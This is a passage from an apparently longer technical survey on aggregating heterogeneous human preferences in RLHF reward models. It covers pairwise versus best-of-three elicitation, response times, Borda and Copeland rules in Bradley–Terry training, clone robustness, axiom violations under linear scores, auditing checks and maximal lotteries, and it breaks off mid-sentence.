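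The theorem is compatible with the 90–10 example because it assumes that every arrow has the same length. Someone who feels twenty times as strongly about everything gives the same answers as a milder person with the same priorities, and the method counts them equally. In the example, it would put A ahead by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The theorem also requires questions that point in every direction, whereas the example has a single pair of replies. Varied questions show how a person trades off one feature of a reply against another, but not how strongly one person feels compared with another.

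Averages also don't show how evenly a reply's benefits are spread. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply that gives everyone 2 units of utility with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but anyone who cares about inequality would choose the first. Making that choice requires knowing how preferences vary between people, which is impossible to learn if each person compares only one pair of replies.

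Win rates from pairwise comparisons cannot always distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this with a population split into two halves whose weights are exact opposites. If people in one half choose the first reply in a pair with probability p, people in the other half choose it with probability 1 − p. The overall win rate is therefore 50 per cent, the same as if nobody had a preference. This holds for every pair, so asking about more pairs does not help.

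### Two answers from the same person

A developer can tell general indifference from a bitter split by having each person answer two related questions and keeping each person's answers together. Suppose one question is whether to answer a risky biology question in full, and the other is whether to do the same for a similar question in chemistry. Each question taken alone splits evenly both when half the population firmly favours disclosure and half firmly opposes it, and when everyone is indifferent and picks at random. But in the divided population everyone says yes to both or no to both, while in the indifferent one half the people give one yes and one no.

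Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of types, which is the share of the population with each possible θ. With one comparison per person, the developer learns what share of the population has a θ on each side of every dividing plane. These shares determine the average of any quantity that changes sign when θ is replaced by −θ, but they give no information about quantities that stay the same, such as the squares used to measure spread. With two answers from each person, the developer can also estimate the average of a product of two sign-changing quantities, and any quantity that stays the same can be built from such products.

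The proof relies on several conditions:

- utilities are weighted sums of features that the developer already knows how to measure;
- all arrows have the same length;
- the people are a random sample;
- the developer can find a prompt and two replies for any direction.

The main proof also assumes that people always choose the reply they prefer, but the result extends to choices with errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The requirement for questions in every direction is hard to meet in practice, because a developer can only ask about replies that a person or model has written.

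The number of people needed is a further obstacle. Measuring the spread of preferences takes a number roughly proportional to d, which is manageable, but finer detail takes many more. For the third moment, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, the guaranteed sample size grows as d² with three comparisons per person and as (d + 1)¹¹ with two. With ten features, that is 100 against about 285 billion, before constant factors. These are upper bounds, so a better method might need far fewer people, but for now the result on full recovery from two comparisons mainly shows that it is possible.

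A single graded question can replace a pair of ordinary ones. The developer asks whether the person *strongly* prefers one reply, which in the model means that θ · q exceeds some threshold between 0 and 1. For almost every threshold, the answers determine the whole distribution. They distinguish a divided population, where many people report strong preferences on the contested questions, from an indifferent one, where nobody does. Many datasets already record whether a preference is strong or weak. The method assumes that everyone means the same thing by "strongly", and Ge and colleagues leave open how many people it would require.

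When each annotator answers many questions, a developer can look for groups of annotators directly. Chidambaram and colleagues start with several copies of a model, one for each suspected group. They estimate the probability that an annotator belongs to each group from how well each copy predicts that annotator's choices. They then retrain every copy with those probabilities as weights, and repeat both steps. The procedure requires a persistent label for each annotator, though not a name, and the developer has to choose the number of groups.

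### Choosing the best of three

Chidambaram and colleagues also show that a developer can avoid linking each person's answers by offering three replies at once. Suppose half the population scores the full answer, the general guidance and the refusal at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half scores them at −2, 0 and 2. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But if people choose among all three, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their scores, only about 12 per cent pick the guidance, compared with a third if everyone were indifferent. A 2012 econometric theorem by Fox and colleagues implies that one such choice per person is enough to determine the distribution of weights, given unlimited people, scores that are linear in the features, and enough variety in the replies.

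*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. It assumes that the population's utilities for a set of replies follow a multivariate normal distribution, whose correlations show whether people who like one reply tend to like another. With three or more replies, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce the same pairwise win rates. Asking people to choose the best of three replies identifies a single combination, apart from a shift and a change of scale that no choice could reveal.

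In the original example of 100 people, 75 prefer guidance to refusal, but only 35 would pick guidance from all three replies. Subtracting 35 from 75 gives the extra information that the other 40 must rank the full answer first, guidance second and refusal third.

Their bound on the amount of data needed assumes that every ordering of any three replies has at least some minimum probability, γ. The bound grows with the square of the number of replies, which they show is close to the best possible, but also with γ to the power −24. If the rarest ordering has a probability of 5 per cent, that factor alone is about 10³¹, so the bound can't be used to estimate how much data a real project would need.

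In experiments, the researchers gave several models a person's ranking of four items and tested whether they could predict the person's choice between two others. In simulated data where only the correlations carried information, a model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79 per cent of the time, and one trained on pairs was right 50 per cent of the time. On real data about films, jokes and sushi, best-of-three training improved accuracy over training on pairs by at most 5 percentage points, and a standard model that ignores correlations did nearly as well. Correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. When the task was to pick the best two kinds of sushi, the standard model chose two cuts of tuna, while the best-of-three model chose tuna and sea urchin, which appeal to different people.

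### Response times as a measure of intensity

How long people take to choose can also indicate how much they care. The *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of decision-making in psychology, describes a choice as a running total of evidence that starts at zero and moves at random, with a steady drift equal to the person's utility gap between the options. The person chooses when the total reaches a threshold, +b for one option or −b for the other. A large gap usually leads to a quick choice. If timing is ignored, the choice probabilities are exactly those of Bradley–Terry.

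Setting b to ½ in the 90–10 example makes the choices match the earlier figures. The 10 per cent who prefer B by 20 units then decide about nine times as fast as the other 90 per cent, so choices for B are quicker on average than choices for A. In the population where everyone prefers A by 0.654, which has the same win rate, choices for A and B take equally long, so response times can distinguish the two populations.

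Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, turn this into an estimator. They code each choice as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time, and take the average. They prove that with the right weights this average is an unbiased estimate of the average utility gap, however preferences vary in the population. The weights depend on b, which they estimate from the fastest responses. The method needs only one anonymous choice per person. On simulated data and on real choices between money sooner and money later, it matched a version given b in advance, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased however much data they used.

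The method depends on the assumption that everybody has the same threshold. If they don't, a cautious person who waits for more evidence will seem to have weaker preferences than they do, and a hasty person will seem to have stronger ones. The method needs a shared threshold to compare one person's utilities with another's, so Arrow's objection to such comparisons applies to this assumption. Reading time is another difficulty, because two long replies may take minutes to read but seconds to judge. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems. Standard preference datasets don't yet include response times, so nobody knows how well the method works on judgements about AI replies. Annotators who learned that speed counts could also click faster to gain influence.

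### Do people stand by their answers?

All these methods assume that choices reveal fixed preferences, perhaps with some error. Boerstler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking the same participants which patient should receive a scarce kidney, in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers roughly 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average. They did so more often on cases they found difficult and took longer to decide, as one would expect if they saw little difference between the options.

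Instability of this size doesn't make moral surveys worthless, but it does mean that a single answer is weak evidence about a particular person. It also makes some apparent disagreement an accident of when the question was asked. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show how to measure that part. They define *persistent disagreement*, τ, by coding answers as +1 and −1, taking each person's long-run average answer, and computing the variance of these averages across people. They prove that

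τ = 2 × (how often two different people disagree − how often one person, asked twice, gives different answers)

On the question where 50 annotators chose a full answer and 50 a refusal, two people picked at random disagree half the time. If the same person gives a different answer 15 per cent of the time when asked again, τ is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. If people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, τ is 0 and the split is all noise. An "I can't say" option then measures how many people have no preference either way.

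Saravanan and colleagues suggest asking more questions if many people have no view, and considering different answers for different people if few lack a view but τ is high. If both τ and the share of people with no view are low, they suggest treating the disagreement as error and averaging it out. In simulations with 512 anonymous choices per question and up to 64 extra answers of each kind, only the combination of repeated questions and an abstention option reliably led to the right action. The formal guarantee requires more data, about 15,000 repeated pairs and 61,000 ordinary choices for one question, with both quantities at least 0.1 from the cut-off and 95 per cent confidence.

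Repeating a question can inflate τ, because people who remember their first answer may give it again to be consistent. Missing context also inflates τ, as when some annotators picture a pharmacist and others a teenager. Saravanan and colleagues cite an analysis of preference datasets that traced disagreement more to vague tasks and differences over style and refusals than to simple mistakes. A contradictory safety label may therefore result from faulty instructions, which repeating the question would not reveal.

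### Sampling people and issues

Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats generalizing from the sampled people and prompts to the rest as a statistical learning problem. The data are randomly drawn pairs of an issue and one person's preference on it. A mechanism uses these pairs to choose a collective position on every issue at once, from a limited set of candidates. For a language model, the candidates are the policies that training can produce.

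When every issue is a yes-or-no question, a candidate's score is the share of people who agree with it, averaged over issues according to their importance. The danger is overfitting: with many candidates to choose from, some will match the sample by luck. Qiu proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's score in the sample is within ε of its score in the population if the number of pairs is at least

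(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here c is a constant and V is the *VC dimension* of the candidate set, the largest number of issues on which the candidates can produce every possible combination of answers. The candidate with the most agreement in the sample is therefore within 2ε of the best in the population. Halving the error takes a little over four times as much data, and a more flexible model needs more data.

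The bound shows how data requirements grow, but it doesn't give a usable number for a language model because V is enormous. It also depends on random sampling. Hiring more annotators from the same pool reduces chance error but doesn't make the pool more representative of the public. A rare but dangerous kind of request will barely affect the result unless the developer gives it extra weight when sampling issues. Since agreement counts every person equally, even a perfectly representative sample would still favour A in the 90–10 example.

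Arrow's problem returns when issues have three or more options. Qiu proves that if every combination of rankings is allowed, no mechanism based on such samples can satisfy probabilistic versions of unanimity and independence together with a convergence condition. A second theorem covers restricted candidate sets, where the choice on one issue may limit the choice on another. Under stronger versions of independence and convergence, the impossibility holds exactly when at least one issue has a cyclic structure that Qiu calls *cyclically privileged*. Every issue has this structure in Arrow's original setting. Collecting more data therefore removes sampling error but does not resolve the conflict between the axioms.

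### Choosing what to ask

The right question depends on which decision the answers have to support:

| What the developer needs to know | Least demanding question | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two replies more people prefer | One forced choice per person | The people are a random sample |
| Which reply is best on average | One choice each over widely varied pairs, or one timed choice | Everyone has the same overall strength of preference, or the same decision threshold |
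| How preferences vary between people | Two linked choices, one graded choice or one best-of-three choice | Utilities follow the assumed form, usually a weighted sum of known features |
| Whether people stand by their answers | The same question twice | People don't just repeat what they remember saying |
| Whether people have a view at all | A choice with an "I can't say" option | People use the option when it applies |

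A developer doesn't need to ask every participant every kind of question. Saravanan and colleagues envisage a large body of ordinary anonymous choices, with repeated questions for a smaller subset of people. The repeated questions are most useful on contested prompts, since a pair on which 98 per cent agree leaves little disagreement to explain. Best-of-three questions suit a project that cannot record which answers came from the same person, though they require more reading per question. Where strength of feeling could overturn the majority's choice, as in the 90–10 example, it is worth collecting both graded answers and response times. They rest on different assumptions, so a conclusion that both support is safer than one that depends on either alone.

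No kind of comparison shows whether a person finds either reply acceptable. Someone who picks general guidance over a full answer may think that both are too dangerous to release, or that both are fine. If a decision depends on this, the developer has to ask people to accept or reject each reply separately.

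## The voting rule inside reward-model training

Most developers have only anonymous choices between two replies, and they fit one Bradley–Terry model to all of them. Under ideal conditions, the fitted model ranks replies by their *Borda scores*, the average win rates mentioned earlier. Ranking by these scores is a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in eighteenth-century France.

### Why the fit ranks replies by Borda score

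Suppose the developer knows every pairwise win rate in the population, gives every pair of replies equal weight, and lets each reply take any score at all. Write P(y, z) for the share of people who prefer y to z, and σ for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training then looks for the scores r that minimise

L(r) = −Σ P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different replies. The proof takes three steps.

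1. Change the score of one reply, y, and hold the others fixed. For each rival z, two terms in the sum contain r(y). The term for people who prefer y has slope −P(y, z) · (1 − σ(r(y) − r(z))), and the term for people who prefer z has slope (1 − P(y, z)) · σ(r(y) − r(z)). Together they come to σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), which is the predicted win rate minus the true one.
2. At the minimum these slopes add up to zero over all rivals. For every y, therefore, Σ P(y, z) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)). The fitted scores may get individual pairs wrong, but they reproduce each reply's average win rate exactly.
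3. Add ½ to both sides, as if each reply also met itself and drew. The right-hand side is now f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all replies, including y. The function f is the same for every reply and always rises with t. A reply therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate.

Halpern and colleagues give this proof in a slightly more general form and trace its central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues restate the result for RLHF and add a small penalty on large scores, because otherwise a reply that everybody prefers to all others would need an infinite score. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the penalty adds a multiple of r(y) to the right-hand side of the equation in step 2. That side still rises with the score, so the order stays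 the same.

For the three replies to the risky biology question, the calculation gives:

| Reply | Win rates against the other two | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer (F) | 0.65 against G, 0.40 against R | 0.525 | 0.07 |
| General guidance (G) | 0.35 against F, 0.75 against R | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Refusal (R) | 0.60 against F, 0.25 against G | 0.425 | −0.20 |

G wins even though 65 of the 100 people prefer F to G, because G's large margin over R makes up for that loss. The fitted scores are wrong for every pair. They predict that 48 per cent prefer F to G, when 65 per cent do, and that 57 per cent prefer F to R, when 40 per cent do. The two errors for F cancel, so its predicted and actual averages are both 52.5 per cent, as the proof requires.

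In a majority cycle, any choice overrides some majority, but Borda's rule can override a majority even when there is no cycle. Suppose 60 people rank three replies A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A is the majority's first choice and beats both rivals by 60 to 40, so its Borda score is 0.6. B loses to A but beats C by 100 to 0, so it scores 0.7 and wins. Halpern and colleagues say the rule favours broadly acceptable options, and cite the classic criticism that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. Whether B is a sensible compromise or unfair to the majority depends on how strongly the 60 prefer A to B, which the rankings don't record.

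### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Many prominent systems reduce their labels to the majority's choice before training, which changes the voting rule. Every P(y, z) becomes 1 or 0, so a reply's average win rate becomes the share of its rivals that it beats by a majority. Ranking options by the number of majority contests they win is *Copeland's rule*, which the mathematician Arthur Copeland described in 1951. In the 60–40 example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A now comes first.

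Copeland's rule ignores the size of each majority. In the biology example, G's 75–25 win counts the same as R's 60–40 win, and all three replies tie because each wins one contest and loses one. The fitted scores are then equal, so they don't steer further training towards any of the three. Discarding the margins, which looks like data cleaning, has turned a narrow win for general guidance into a tie.

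Many pairs in real datasets have only one label. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majorities when one evaluator labels each comparison. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the majority for each pair is then just the one evaluator who labeled it.

### From scores to behaviour

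The exponential formula in the first section, which turns scores into the policy's new probabilities, follows from the training objective. Training maximises the average score minus 1/β times the policy's *KL divergence* from the base model. KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another can't increase the objective, so r(y) − (1/β) · log(new probability of y / old probability of y) must be the same for every reply. Rearranging this gives the formula.

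If the base model gives F, G and R a probability of one third each and β is 10, training changes these to about 33, 65 and 2 per cent. If β is 50, G rises to 97 per cent. G's lead of only 0.025 in Borda score then makes it almost certain to be chosen, and the refusal has almost no chance, even though 60 of 100 people prefer it to a full answer.

The result also depends on the base model. Suppose it produces F 60 per cent of the time, G 10 per cent and R 30 per cent. With β at 10, F rises to about 74 per cent and G to 24 per cent, while R falls to 2 or 3 per cent. G gains most in proportion because it has the highest Borda score, but most users still get the full answer. Borda scores thus determine which replies gain most relative to their starting probability, and a reply that the base model rarely produces can have the highest score and remain uncommon.

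### Adding a copy can change the winner

Borda scores are averages over rivals, so they depend on which rivals are on the list. Suppose the list contains a second version of G, worded differently but equally good in everyone's eyes, so that the two versions tie at 50–50. F now has an extra rival that it beats by 65 to 35, while G has only gained a draw with its twin. F overtakes G. Copies of other replies can change the result in other ways:

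| Replies on the list | F | G | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, G and R | 0.525 | 0.55 | 0.425 | G |
| One extra copy of G | 0.567 | 0.533 | 0.367 | F |
| Three extra copies of F | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 | R |

Adding suitable copies can therefore make any of the three replies win without anyone changing their preferences. Majority labels don't solve the problem. Under Copeland's rule, adding a copy of G breaks the three-way tie in favour of F, which now wins two contests.

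Social choice theorists call the missing property *independence of clones*. Clones are rare in elections but very common in language model output. When a developer samples replies from a model, one substantive answer may appear in ten paraphrases and another only once, and these counts depend more on how the model generates text than on anyone's preferences. Software can merge exact duplicates before training, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

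Procaccia and colleagues turned the property into a requirement for reward models. The requirement uses a measure of distance between replies, such as the distance between the numerical vectors that an embedding model assigns to them. A training method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that when a reply is added within ε of an existing one, the two replies receive scores within δ of each other and no existing score changes by more than δ. The requirement assumes that the data match the population's true win rates before and after the addition. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard Bradley–Terry fitting does not meet this requirement.

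Their remedy gives each reply y a weight w(y), the share of the space of possible replies that lies closer to y than to any other reply on the list. The training loss multiplies the term for each pair by the product of the two replies' weights. The earlier proof still holds with these weights, so the fitted reward model ranks replies by their *weighted* average win rate.

In the biology example, suppose F, G and R start with a third of the space each. Adding a copy of G splits G's third equally, so each version has a weight of one sixth. If each reply also draws with itself, as in step 3 of the proof, the weighted averages are 0.517 for F, 0.533 for G and 0.45 for R before and after the copy is added, so G stays ahead. Real copies don't split the space so neatly. Procaccia and colleagues place three replies at corners of a square with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375, then add a fourth close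 to the third. The fourth reply gets a weight of 0.395 and the third's weight falls to 0.025, so their combined weight is 0.42, up from the third's original 0.375. This kind of shift gets smaller as the copy gets closer to the original.

They prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones, provided that each annotator's opinion changes only gradually with the distance between responses. They also tested it on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, using the same model to simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When they added near-copies to the data, the topic with the highest average score under the standard method switched from romance to art, while the averages under the weighted method hardly changed. They draw no conclusion about how often clones cause problems in practice.

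This guarantee depends heavily on the choice of distance. An embedding may place a full answer very close to the same text with one critical figure removed, even though that difference is what the safety debate is about. The weighted method would then treat them as two versions of one reply and split a single weight between them. Weighting replies by the empty space around them has the opposite risk, because a bizarre reply with no neighbours represents a large region and so gets a large weight. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the problem shifts from finding duplicates to specifying when two replies count as close. Maximal lotteries ignore exact copies without needing a distance, but near-copies can still affect them.

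The theory also assumes many comparisons between every pair of replies, but a newly generated reply often appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest first grouping similar replies and treating each group as a single option, which again requires deciding what counts as similar.

### When scores come from features

So far we have assumed that each reply can have any score. A real reward model has to score replies it has never seen, so it uses a formula to compute scores from features. Changing the formula to suit one reply changes the scores of others. *Differential Voting* (2026) explains that a training loss therefore implements its voting rule only within the set of rankings the model can represent.

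In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest case, which they named *linear social choice*. Each reply's score is a weighted sum θ · x of its features x, as in the work on learning from few comparisons. Each voter has their own weights θ, and the rule must combine the voters' rankings into one that a single θ can produce. This resembles a common design in which a pretrained language model turns each reply into a list of numbers and training fits only a final layer. The linear model is a simplification for the many developers who also train the rest of the network.

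The restriction can change the winner. Suppose the only feature is how much a reply discloses, with R at 0, G at 1 and F at 2. A linear score can rank the replies F, G, R or R, G, F, depending on the sign of θ, but it can never put G first. Fitting the 100 people's choices gives θ ≈ 0.13, so the full answer, F, wins. G, the Borda winner, loses because its feature value lies between the other two. This example goes beyond the model of Ge and colleagues, who assume that some θ can produce each voter's ranking. The 35 people who rank G first violate that assumption.

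Without restrictions on the scores, Borda's rule always satisfies the more basic requirement of unanimity. If everyone prefers y to z, then anyone who prefers z to some third reply also prefers y to it, so y's average win rate must be higher. Ge and colleagues prove that unanimity can fail with linear scores, even when every voter fits the model. Their result holds for any loss that sums ℓ(score of the loser − score of the winner) over all comparisons, provided that ℓ falls below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. Bradley–Terry training and most of its usual replacements meet these conditions. For each such loss, there are replies and voters for which the fitted model scores one reply above another that every voter prefers.

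A small variant of their construction shows how this can happen. Four replies have two features, detail and clarity:

| Reply | Detail | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2 | 1 |
| General guidance | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Revised refusal | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Two-thirds of the voters give detail a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of 4. The other third give detail a weight of −1 and clarity a weight of 0. All of them prefer the revised refusal to the original, the larger group because its extra clarity outweighs the lost detail, and the smaller group because it has less detail. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the comparisons gives detail a weight of about 0.34 and clarity a weight of about 0.19, so it scores the revised refusal 0.0024 lower than the original.

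This happens because the disputed comparisons, which involve large differences in features, largely determine θ. The two refusals are so similar that their scores hardly differ under any moderate θ, so the unanimous pair adds nearly the same amount to the loss whatever the fit. The θ that best predicts the two-to-one splits on the disputed comparisons happens to rank the two refusals in the wrong order.

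Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to spending from a limited budget. When voters disagree about a comparison, the loss penalises a large score gap in either direction, which keeps θ short. Training uses the available length where it reduces the loss most, on comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences in features. They show that capping the length of θ outright can make training reverse a preference even with only one voter.

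The same example violates *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the rule to return a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair if the model can produce one. The larger group's ranking meets this condition, but training reverses one of its pairs. Ge and colleagues prove both this failure and the failure of unanimity for linear scores. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out an incorrect parameter value in the published proof, but add that it can be corrected and that the theorem stands.

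Such violations may be harmless. In the example, with β at 10, a gap of 0.0024 means that training raises the probability of the original refusal relative to the revised one by only about 2 per cent. The theorem shows that the loss doesn't guarantee unanimity, but it doesn't show that large violations are common.

### A rule that keeps both guarantees

Ge and colleagues show that penalising only disagreement with majorities, as in the majority-label method above, secures pairwise majority consistency. But they also prove that any linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority contest must violate unanimity on some profile. Such a rule treats a 51–49 result the same as a 100–0 result, so when no θ satisfies every majority, it may override a unanimous preference instead of a narrow majority.

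Their alternative is called *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. It considers only rankings that respect every pairwise preference shared by all voters. The top position goes to the reply with the most majority wins among those that some θ could place first. The rule then fixes that choice and fills the second position in the same way, and so on down the list. Checking whether a reply can take a given position means testing whether some θ satisfies a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can do quickly.

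The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. If most voters rank a reply first, the rule does too, and moving the winning reply up in a voter's ranking never makes it lose. The rule doesn't need complete rankings from everyone, as long as the developer can estimate the majorities and the unanimous pairs. It helps little with the biology example, because all three replies tie on majority wins and the tie-break decides. It also works on a finite list of replies, and the number of checks can grow with the square of the list's length, so it is hard to apply to a dataset with a new pair of replies for every label. Ge and colleagues present their work as a way to compare methods, not as an attempt to outperform existing ones.

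### Do larger models or better data help?

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that making the reward model more flexible is not enough to fix the problems caused by restricting the scores. For polynomial scores of any fixed degree k, they construct an example with k(k + 1) + 2 replies (112 for degree 10) and only two features and three voters, on which training violates both unanimity and majority consistency. They prove a similar result for unanimity with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on the size of their parameters. They conjecture that this result extends to deeper networks and to transformers.

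In all these results, the model's size is fixed before the problematic dataset is chosen. They therefore rule out a fixed model that is safe on every dataset. A network large enough to fit every reply on a given list separately still behaves like the unrestricted case on that list, so it respects unanimity there.

Greater flexibility can itself add error. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts: the information lost when the features can't distinguish two replies, and the error that remains because no set of scores can reproduce a majority cycle. If the features can't distinguish guidance from refusal, the two merge into a single rival, which F beats 52.5 per cent of the time. This removes the cycle but loses the information that 75 people prefer guidance to refusal. Richer features restore that information and bring back the cycle. In experiments on synthetic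 data and on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

Hollender and Kraiczy had more success changing the data. They represent each comparison as a vector, the difference between the two replies' features. If these vectors point in every direction equally often and all have the same length, and at least two voters differ, linear scores satisfy unanimity under a broad class of losses that includes Bradley–Terry. Each voter's share of the loss then depends only on the length of θ and the angle between θ and that voter's weights. If θ opposes a direction that every voter favours, turning it towards that direction without changing its length reduces its angle to every voter's weights, which lowers the loss for all of them. A θ that violates unanimity therefore cannot minimise the loss.

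Both conditions matter, because unanimity can fail if the arrows' lengths vary with direction, even when the directions are uniform. Rescaling each arrow before computing the loss easily equalises the lengths. Covering all directions evenly in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions is much harder, since real replies don't vary in arbitrary ways.

Majority consistency fails even on this ideal data, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable there. With two types of voter, it would require the model to follow the first type completely if that type made up 51 per cent of voters, but to switch completely to the second if the first type's share fell to 49 per cent. In many applications, a blend of the two would be more reasonable.

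The "voters" can also be read as principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Unanimity is common among three principles, though rare among hundreds of annotators. If the reward model violated unanimity here, it would give a higher score to a reply that is worse on all three principles.

### How often violations occur

Hollender and Kraiczy's results are theoretical and come with no frequencies. Nasipuri and colleagues measured some. They used data from the Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups find common ground, in which five people ranked four statements written by a language model. They pooled 500 of these small elections, which gave 2,000 statements, represented each by 768 features, and fitted linear scores in three ways. The figures are the percentages of preferences that the fitted scores reversed:

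| Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24 | 22.71 | 17.51 |
| Least total slack | 0.65 | 1.91 | 1.59 |
| Least slack plus a penalty on wrong pairs | 0.44 | 1.72 | 1.39 |

The two alternatives start from a relaxed model in which each reply's score is θ · x plus its own correction, or *slack*. A linear program finds the θ and slacks that minimize the total size of the slacks while ensuring that every unanimous or majority preference holds by at least a fixed margin η. If the majority preferences form cycles, the method first drops enough of them to break the cycles, but never drops a unanimous preference. A solution always exists, even when leximax Copeland has none because no θ satisfies all the unanimous preferences.

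For a list of m replies, the minimum total slack is at most about η · m²/4, and some datasets require at least half of that. But slack cannot be used for new replies, so the developer has to deploy θ without it, and violations can then return. The last method in the table therefore also penalises each comparison that θ gets wrong without slack, by the amount θ falls short.

On this evidence, ordinary fitting rarely reverses a unanimous preference but often reverses a majority preference when opinion is divided. Any method that approximates Borda's rule can be expected to reverse some majorities. A different θ on the same features reverses fewer than 2 per cent of them, so the features are not the main cause of the reversals.

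The improvement may not be as large in practice. The alternative methods receive the unanimous and majority preferences as constraints, and the test counts violations of those same preferences, so it measures fit to known data rather than accuracy on new statements. The scores also come from a fixed embedding, whereas developers often adapt the whole network. Unanimity among five people is also a low bar, because five people choosing at random would agree on a pair one time in sixteen.

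### Checks on a trained reward model

An auditor can first ask whether the developer trained on individual votes, which should produce Borda's rule, or on majority labels, which should produce Copeland's. For a few dozen contested prompts, the auditor can then collect many votes on every pair from a short list of replies and compute the Borda scores. If the model's ranking matches the Borda scores but contradicts a majority, the voting rule is the cause and a larger network will not help. If the ranking differs from the Borda scores, the likely causes are the features, the choice of training pairs or poor generalisation.

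This comparison takes many votes. In the biology example, G leads F by only 0.025, and the auditor would need about 2,100 independent votes on each of the three pairs to detect that lead at two standard errors. With fewer votes, it is better to report F and G as tied and look for larger discrepancies.

The auditor next takes the pairs on which all annotators agreed and counts how often the model scores the rejected reply higher, preferably on prompts not used in training. The auditor then asks more people about the pairs that fail, because five annotators will all give the same answer about 17 per cent of the time even when people are split 70–30 on the question. For violations that this second round confirms, the score gap multiplied by β measures how much they affect behaviour.

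For a model with a linear final layer, a linear program can check whether any θ satisfies all the confirmed unanimous pairs. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, no θ works exactly when some non-negative weights on the required comparisons, not all zero, make the weighted feature differences sum to zero. The score gaps, weighted the same way, would then also sum to zero, so they can't all be positive. In that case the model needs different features. If such a θ exists, the fault lies in the loss or the data, and the developer can add the violated pairs as constraints.

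To test for the effect of clones, an auditor can add paraphrases of one reply to the training comparisons, refit at least the final layer of the reward model, and see whether the ranking of the other replies changes. Scoring paraphrases with the finished model is not enough, because it shows whether near-copies get similar scores but not whether their presence in the training data distorted the scores of other replies. The test is worth repeating with paraphrases of each main type of reply, since copies of G helped the full answer in the example and copies of F helped the refusal.

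Hollender and Kraiczy suggest examining the training comparisons. Each comparison can be represented as a vector of the feature differences between its two responses. Once these vectors are scaled to equal length, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, shows whether a few kinds of difference dominate. If most pairs differ in verbosity and hardly any in hazardous detail, the reward model has had little training in how to score hazardous detail. The auditor can also plot the vectors' original lengths, because pairs with large feature differences have more influence on the fit.

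Finally, the auditor should sample replies from the base model and the trained policy on the same contested prompts and compare how often each type of reply appears. If refusals fall from 30 to 2 per cent on a question that closely divided the annotators, training has turned a small difference in scores into the near-total exclusion of refusals. Lowering β would reduce this effect without changing the reward model.

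## Using a lottery when majorities form a cycle

Every ranking of the full answer (F), the general guidance (G) and the refusal (R) overrides a majority of the 100 people, and strong training then means users see almost only the top-ranked reply. A lottery gives each reply a fixed probability instead of naming a single winner. The best-known way to choose those probabilities is the *maximal lottery*, which Halpern and colleagues trace to work by Kreweras in the 1960s.

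### The majority margin as a game

The *majority margin* M(y, z) is the share of people who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. For the three replies, the margins of the row over the column are:

| | F | G | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| G | −0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| R | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0 |

This table also defines a game. Two players each name a reply without seeing the other's choice, and the row player receives the margin from the column player. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is *zero-sum*. As in rock-paper-scissors, a player who always names the same reply will lose to an opponent who notices, so it is safer to randomise. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats in expected margin. To confirm that a lottery is maximal, it is enough to check it against each single reply, because its expected margin against any other lottery is an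 average of its expected margins against single replies.

Finding one is a linear program: choose probabilities p that sum to 1 so as to make the worst expected margin, v, as high as possible. Both players face the same options, so neither can guarantee more than 0, and von Neumann's minimax theorem ensures that 0 is attainable. With v = 0, the constraints are:

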